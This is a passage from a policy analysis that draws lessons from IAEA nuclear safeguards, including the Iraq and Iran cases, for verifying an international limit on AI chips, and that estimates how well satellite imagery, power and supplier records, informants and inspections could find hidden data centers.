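The accounts did not reveal any of this because they could only show whether declared material was missing, and none was. Iraq supplied the secret program with uranium it had never declared, so more accurate measurements at Tuwaitha would not have revealed the program.

Iraq had broken its agreement, since INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including any it fails to declare. But the inspectors had few means of finding out. On routine visits, which they had to keep to a minimum, they could enter only "strategic points" agreed in advance. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if the state's information seemed inadequate, but without a lead they had little basis for asking. They also had to consult the state and get its agreement first, and if it refused,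 the dispute went to the IAEA's board.

Iraq also came close to exploiting the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait, it started a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build one bomb. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, which might have been months away. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work.

### Wider powers after 1991

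Iraq's program and a later dispute over North Korea's declarations persuaded the IAEA that verification also had to cover possible undeclared material and activities. The agency could take some new measures under existing agreements, but others required more legal authority. It sought that authority through the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can visit any building on it with as little as two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples at locations the state has not declared.

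Environmental sampling works because enrichment and plutonium separation release tiny particles. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth, and a laboratory measures the mix of isotopes in individual particles. If a country claims never to have enriched uranium, a single particle of highly enriched uranium found there contradicts its declaration. Particles can stay in a building for years after the equipment has gone.

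The third change was to judge each country as a whole. Analysts compare its declarations with trade records, satellite images, scientific papers and inspection results to see whether they are consistent. A country that buys parts for enrichment machines but declares no enrichment would need to explain why. The IAEA's glossary (2022) describes a growing emphasis on such "State as a whole" considerations. Member states asked the IAEA to clarify the approach in 2013, and it did so in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Russia and some others worried that the approach could let rival governments steer inspectors with their own intelligence. China or the United States could raise the same objection to using intelligence to check chips.

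Many states have not accepted these powers. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements and 137 of them also had an additional protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the declared material. Even with short-notice access, the IAEA needs years of evidence to conclude that a country has no secret activities.

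### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran's two best-known enrichment plants became public in different ways, but neither was revealed by a gap in Iran's nuclear material accounts. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group did not say that the site was for enrichment, but independent analysts worked that out from satellite images a few months later, once they knew where to look. Western intelligence agencies had probably been watching the site already.

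IAEA officials first visited Natanz in February 2003 and found underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the plant. Under the rule it then followed, a state had to supply design information only 180 days before a plant received nuclear material. The IAEA had already asked states to accept a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as the state decides to build.

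Inspectors then used samples to check Iran's claim that it had never tested centrifuges with uranium. Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for months and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and Iran admitted in October 2003 that it had tested centrifuges there.

Fordow is a smaller plant than Natanz, built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that others knew. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France made it public, and American officials said they had followed its construction for years. Inspectors first visited Fordow in October, although they had been visiting Natanz regularly all along.

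The first lead therefore came from exiles in one case and from intelligence agencies in the other. According to Baker, inspectors normally receive voluntary tips from governments with spies and satellites, add their own limited information, and then investigate a suspect site. The inspectors contributed most by establishing what Iran had done there and showing other countries evidence that did not depend on trusting the US government.

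We know only about the secret sites that were discovered, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of such sites intelligence agencies find. But the cases show that a large plant can remain unknown to inspectors for years in a country they visit often.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already counted. The IAEA conducted near-daily inspections in Iran until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspections stopped on 13 June, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

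The IAEA knew almost exactly how much uranium enriched up to 60 percent Iran had at that moment. Its report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of the United*, estimates the stock at 440.9 kilograms, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

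Some inspectors returned under an agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 and visited undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran research reactor, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. Iran declared the agreement over in November, after the UN reimposed sanctions. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. From then until the June 2026 report, inspectors visited only Bushehr, which is not where Iran kept the enriched uranium.

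As of its next available report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or a further 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times. The agency lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, which does not mean that Iran has moved the uranium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had stayed near the Isfahan enrichment plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

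Iran declared the Isfahan enrichment plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, though diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, but could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

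Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1 in February 2021, and the IAEA has had no access to its centrifuge workshops since then. For more than four years, the agency counted Iran's uranium without knowing how many centrifuges Iran was building, and some of those centrifuges could now be in a plant that nobody has found. An AI verifier would be in a similar position if it could still visit data centers but had lost access to chip factories.

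An agreement on chips could fail in the same way. If a state with 2 million registered H100s expelled the inspectors, any of those chips could be hidden within weeks, however accurate the register had been. But the chips would be much easier to find than the uranium. The 440 kilograms of uranium would fit on a few trucks, including its containers, and needs no electricity in storage. Two million H100s would need about 2,000 megawatts to run, although the first 1,300 to disappear would need only about 1.3 megawatts.

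### Where chips differ from uranium

Finished chips are easier to count than bulk nuclear material because they are separate items with serial numbers. Each one is either in its rack or not, so there is no equivalent of the 80 kilograms of measurement error at the plutonium plant. INFCIRC/153 also treats separate items differently from bulk material. A chip verifier's uncertainty comes from dummy chips, clerical errors and, inside the factory, scrap that may still work.

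AI chips also have fewer sources of supply than uranium. Iraq could extract uranium from phosphate ore, but no state can make a competitive AI chip from materials outside the supply chain described earlier. A verifier who controlled the chip factories would therefore have closed the route that Iraq used. The main exceptions are chips made before monitoring began and factories in a country that shuts inspectors out.

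Chips leave less evidence behind than nuclear material does, which helps anyone evading a chip agreement. A room that once held 1,000 H100s would contain nothing as telling as the uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric. Inspectors might find heavy cables, cooling pipes and marks where racks stood, but any data center would leave those. The operator can also wipe the logs. Inspectors would therefore need faster access than they did in Iran, where a delay of several months failed to remove the evidence. With a day's notice, an evader could truck the chips away and leave inspectors with nothing to test.

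Suspicion is harder to justify for AI chips than for highly enriched uranium. The uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it where it shouldn't be is alarming in itself. Businesses use millions of AI chips, so finding an unregistered cluster would prove that someone broke the registration rules, but not that they were running a dangerous project.

Nuclear inspectors already work with fractions as small as those chip inspectors would face. Under the draft treaty, as little as 0.0004 percent of the world's chips could be dangerous. The IAEA has well over 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, so one significant quantity is about 0.0005 percent of the total. But nuclear inspectors have two advantages. Most of their material is plutonium in used fuel, which is radioactive and useless for a bomb until a special plant has separated it, whereas stolen chips work as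 soon as someone plugs them in. The amount of material they must detect also changes little from year to year, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that matter.

The IAEA's rule for deadlines, that a verifier should notice a loss before the evader can use it, can also be applied to chips. The deadline is then the time the missing chips would need to complete a banned run. Under the draft treaty, that is about a year for 80 H100s, 22 days for 1,300 and three days for 10,000. Monthly inspections would be frequent enough to catch the smallest of these losses in time but far too infrequent for the largest, for which verifiers would need cameras or location checks that report every day.

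### Baker's lessons and their weak points

According to Baker, the strongest widely used verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that system is safeguards with an additional protocol. The older safeguards repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, though Baker notes that every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Baker concludes from this history that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed.

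The most practical lesson is to start early with an incomplete system. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, which governments expanded when a failure created the political will. Baker would therefore give a first AI agreement flexible powers so that its members could close gaps quickly. Methods for inspecting chips without exposing their owners' secrets also need to be ready beforehand. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would then cost about as much as nuclear ones or less, provided that ordinary consumer chips can't be used as a loophole.

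The record of success is limited evidence, since by Baker's count each of the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. A system with a 50 percent chance of detecting each attempt would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The count leaves out any attempt that was never discovered. States also choose whether to accept an additional protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse or, like Iran, to stop applying it.

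Waiting for failures to show how verification should be improved is risky if the first failure could be catastrophic. Iraq's nuclear program was discovered because Iraq invaded a neighbor and lost the war that followed. Had it waited a few years, inspectors working under the old safeguards might have kept confirming that the declared fuel was in place. Governments could reform the system afterwards because Iraq had no bomb. If a single secret training run produced a catastrophic AI system, they might not be able to make such reforms. This risk supports Baker's case for granting broad powers in advance, and is also a reason against starting with a system known to have large gaps.

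One of Baker's reassurances has also become less convincing. States may object to revealing where their data centers are, and Baker answers that nearly all countries have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Since 2023, however, states have bombed declared Iranian facilities in two wars. Both campaigns followed IAEA findings, according to The Business Times, and Iran accuses the attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Although this sequence doesn't prove that information from inspectors guided the bombing, a government asked to register its largest AI clusters could reasonably fear that the register would be used to choose targets.

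Two nuclear powers may worry less that declaring their sites would expose them to attack, because each can deter an attack and already knows where most of the other's large data centers are. The worry would be greater for a smaller state, and greatest for any site that satellites had not yet found. An agreement could keep exact locations secret, for example by having owners deposit encrypted coordinates that inspectors may open only for a visit. This would protect small sites until the first inspection, but it would also prevent analysts from comparing the full list with satellite images.

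## Searching for undeclared AI data centers

A large country has millions of commercial buildings, and inspectors can visit only a few of them. A verifier without a lead therefore has to search in stages, starting with cheap methods that cover the whole country, then examining fewer places more closely at each stage, and finally requesting an inspection.

The table shows such a search for one hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents in a country with a million buildings that could hold it. The success rates are invented.

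| Stage | Innocent buildings left | Chance that the hidden site is still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Wide satellite screening | 10,000 | 80% |
| Power and procurement data | 1,000 | 64% |
| Closer images | 50 | 58% |
| Human sources and local records | 10 | 52% |

Inspecting every building left on the list would reveal the hidden site only about half the time, even though no stage had more than a 20 percent chance of dropping it. The verifier can miss fewer sites by keeping more buildings on the list. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power data as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. If the verifier kept every building flagged by either of the first two checks, instead of only those flagged by both, the chance of keeping the hidden site would rise from 64 to 96 percent, but the list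 would grow from 1,000 buildings to about 109,000.

An informant's tip can add a building directly to the inspectors' list. If informants had an independent 30 percent chance of naming the hidden site, the overall chance of finding it would rise from 52 to 66 percent.

### Cooling equipment and the size of a site

A large data center looks different from other buildings mainly because of its cooling equipment. At about 10 megawatts, chillers pass the servers' heat to water, and cooling towers outside release that heat by evaporating some of the water. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this kind of system makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 1-megawatt site normally uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground that blow air over a coil. Each can remove roughly a megawatt of heat, so the site needs only one or two. At 100 kilowatts, ordinary air-conditioning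 units are enough.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power | Detectable if undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hard |
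| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

The building statistics support the last row better than the middle one. About 3 percent of all commercial buildings have central chillers, and about the same share of the smaller ones have cooling towers. In a country with 5 million commercial buildings, 3 percent would be 150,000, which is too many to inspect but still narrows the search. The 10-megawatt site is easier to identify because it needs an array of tall towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. An ordinary building of that size might have one small tower on its roof, if it has any.

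The 6-megawatt sites of 5,000 H100s described earlier could reasonably use either kind of cooling. Scher and Thiergart note that some H100 servers need only air cooling, while newer chips that require liquid cooling might be easier to recognize.

The sizes in the table will go out of date as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency projected for Google's fifth Omaha building, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a 10-megawatt site could hold nearly 50,000.

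Some forbidden work needs far less compute than any site in the table has. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The paper's author knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

### A classifier that missed four small sites

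Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies satellite images as showing a data center or not. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Missing all four small data centers proves little, because a program that could recognize half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it offers no evidence about a 6-megawatt site like the one Scher and Thiergart describe. The perfect score for larger sites may also be partly luck, since a program that recognized only 86 percent of them would have a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

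How well a search works also depends on how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report. If it did so 1 percent of the time, scanning a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

FAS is more pessimistic about searching from scratch. It warns that analysts may be unable to find even *hyperscale* data centers (at least 50 to 100 megawatts) without already knowing where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. A windowless hall may be a warehouse, and a data center in a hot country may keep its electrical equipment indoors. FAS says automatic detection is still mostly an idea and would need many training images. Clymer's program is an early attempt, but it sorted a small set of images, which is much easier than searching a country.

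Cost is another obstacle. FAS reports that commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. Governments with their own satellites can avoid this cost, and others could start with free images from the European Sentinel satellites, whose pixels are 10 meters across. A Sentinel image from October 2024 showed the outline of the new Ajman data center. Ajman's planned 100,000 square meters would fill about 1,000 pixels, but a 2,000-square-meter building would fill only 20.

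Free images are therefore most useful for noticing large construction projects, which analysts can then examine in sharper images. FAS says most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so a verifier would have many chances to notice a new one, but far fewer if the owner converted an existing building.

### How much of the world the public catalogs cover

Public researchers have found a growing share of the world's AI data centers. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A year later Epoch AI listed 96 sites, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for servers and network equipment. Its latest estimate of the share, from early December 2026, is 46 percent.

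The average site in the catalog has about 157 megawatts of power, nearly 16 times as much as a site of 10,000 H100s. The five largest sites account for a quarter of the total. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites, so its coverage can rise quickly without showing whether anyone could find the small ones.

The search usually begins with a public clue, such as news, rumors or an entry in an existing database. An owner hiding a data center will try to avoid news coverage and public permits. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI said it would miss some obscure data centers, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

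The 46 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what a determined search would achieve. A verifier could do better with intelligence, private company records and the right to enter buildings. It could also do worse, because most owners in the catalog weren't hiding their sites and many had advertised them.

Coverage also varies by country. Most of the sites in the catalog are in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that its earlier dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025, but only about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China, and it called its coverage of Chinese companies particularly poor. However, using another firm's estimate of China's total, it calculated that the dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing power between 2020 and 2024. The difference may mean that researchers could see some large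 Chinese clusters without identifying their owners or chips.

A verifier could estimate how many sites it has missed by having two teams search separately. If one team found 60 sites, the other found 50, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 100. The teams would have found 80 between them, leaving about 20 undetected. This method would underestimate the number left if both teams tended to miss the same disguised sites.

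### When the owner is hiding the site

An owner who wants to hide a data center can suppress the signs or give them an innocent explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place would be hard to hide, though they can't rule it out. They stress that their estimates for deliberately hidden sites are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside intelligence agencies knows what those agencies can detect.

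Power data have the same weakness as images. A data center draws a large, steady load, but so do many other businesses. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A 10-megawatt data center would not stand out among them. An owner who generates electricity on site may not appear in utility records.

Other sensors help less with a wide search. The heaviest traffic in a training cluster stays inside the building, so eavesdroppers would see only occasional data transfers. Distributed training sends more traffic between sites, but an evader can encrypt it. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from pumps and fans, even underground, but somebody has to place them near the site, so they can only help to confirm a suspicion.

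An agreement could make concealing a data center a violation in itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and banned interference with that monitoring. A similar rule for data centers would let governments object to deliberate concealment before they could prove what a site contained. They would still have to show that a roof or a tunnel had no ordinary purpose.

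### Supplier records

A data center needs many specialized parts besides AI chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to look for hidden sites. For example, a maker of large chillers and cooling towers might have delivered a 10-megawatt cooling plant to an address where nobody has declared a data center.

Like satellite images, this evidence gets weaker as sites get smaller, because ordinary businesses buy the same small cooling units in large numbers. But an evader that sets up 100 small sites may order 100 identical containers, and that order could attract attention even if none of the sites did. To avoid this, the evader would have to spread its purchases among many suppliers and accept less uniform equipment.

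Public purchasing records can reveal chips in unexpected places. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses contract awards by Chinese universities, including one by Minzu University of China for a facial recognition server. These records exist because the universities bought through open procedures. A secret military project would probably avoid such procedures, but its suppliers might not, particularly if they also sell to civilian customers.

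The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project with C4ADS that used the same approach to look for secret nuclear trade, applying machine learning to public data. Buyers in this trade use front companies and forged documents, but they still rely on ordinary banks and shipping firms, which keep records. AI hardware is harder to screen this way because it has far more lawful buyers than equipment for making nuclear material.

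### Whistleblowers, defectors and intelligence

The first leads to Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow came from exiles and intelligence agencies, and human sources may be just as important for finding data centers. Scher and colleagues point out that AI researchers, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and many others would know something about a hidden site. They expect tips to help foreign inspectors most, because domestic authorities have other ways to get the same information.

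The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to keep a large project secret. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, all of whom had passed FBI background checks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, yet it had more than 1,500 leaks. In 1944 its officials wrongly believed that they had kept spies from learning anything substantial, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. An evader may likewise be unable to tell whether a rival has already discovered its secret, which should make intelligence gathering a stronger deterrent.

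A hidden data center would need far fewer people. If each person who knows about it has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63 percent with 1,000 such people but only 5 percent with 50.

Rewards could raise those odds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. If an agreement paid the same share of the value of the hidden chips, an informant who reported 10,000 H100s would earn $31 million to $93 million. The paper also proposes anonymous reporting channels and asylum for informants and their families. The commission's informants mostly report companies and can rely on their government for protection. People who work for a state would be reporting their own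 government, so asylum may matter more to them than money.

Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably sign such an agreement only when many people were worried about AI. That seems reasonable for builders and technicians, but less convincing for the core staff of a secret project, whom the evader would presumably choose because they did not share that worry.

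Intelligence agencies can watch experts as well as buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Agencies could look for unusual hiring or payments for rented chips, and inspectors could interview researchers who might know of a secret project. The paper also considers polygraphs, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. If AI systems take over most of the research, there will be fewer human experts to watch.

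Tips can also be false. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials publicized claims, largely from one defector, that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist. A rival government could also plant a false tip to get inspectors into a sensitive site, so the verifier should check each tip against images, purchases or a second source before acting on it.

### Asking to inspect

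Settling most suspicions requires a visit to the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at short notice at any facility in any member country, and the host has no right to refuse. No government has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

It is hard to say whether challenge inspections work, because members have not used them. Members may not have had strong enough suspicions to request one, or they may have feared embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. A government that demands a visit also risks showing its rival what its spies know. An AI agreement could reduce both risks by giving inspectors a fixed number of visits each year and having them mix suspicious sites with randomly chosen ones, so that the host could not tell which visits followed a tip.

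Inspectors could act on weaker evidence than governments would need to accuse a country of cheating. The estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, refers to diversion that leaves the United States without "unambiguous evidence of violation". The United States might still have ambiguous evidence, such as a strange cooling plant or a missing shipment. A right to inspect on such grounds could produce proof in some of these cases.

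If the owner removed the chips before inspectors arrived, a 10-megawatt cooling plant in a supposed warehouse would still be hard to explain. A site of 100 H100-equivalents leaves much less evidence, and once its container is removed, inspectors may find nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues also expect inspections to struggle with well-hidden sites because inspectors first need to know where to go.

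### Twenty sites instead of one

Scher and Thiergart's evader divides 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. At 40 percent use, the network would need just under ten months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals. Suppose the verifier has a 5 percent chance of finding each site in that time, and that the chances are independent:

> Chance of finding at least one site = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

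The next table compares this with other ways of dividing the same chips. The chances per site are again invented, and they fall in proportion to site size from the second row on.

| Sites | H100s per site | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding at least one | H100s found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 90% | 90% | 90,000 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 5% | 64% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |
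| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 63% | 100 |

Dividing the chips among more sites barely changes the chance that the verifier finds at least one site, but it greatly reduces how many chips the verifier finds. Finding one small site may be enough to prove a violation and deter a cautious government, but it does little to stop a government that is willing to continue, because nearly all of the chips are still running.

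The chances of finding each site are unlikely to be independent, because the same evader would probably build all 20 in a similar way. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the verifier's methods work on that design. If they work, the verifier has a 50 percent chance of finding each site. Otherwise, it finds none. The average chance per site is still 5 percent, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent.

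That difference affects how much a failed search should reassure a government. A government that thought there was a 20 percent chance of such a network should lower its estimate to about 8 percent after a failed search if the chances of finding each site were independent. It should lower its estimate only to about 18 percent if the sites shared a design that the verifier probably couldn't recognize.

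Once the verifier has found one site, shared suppliers and staff can help it find others. An invoice for cooling units might list several addresses, and a technician might have serviced more than one site. If the initial discoveries were independent of one another and each let investigators trace half of the remaining sites, investigators would find about seven of the 20 on average instead of one. An evader could prevent this by using separate suppliers and technicians for every site, but more people would then know that something was being hidden.
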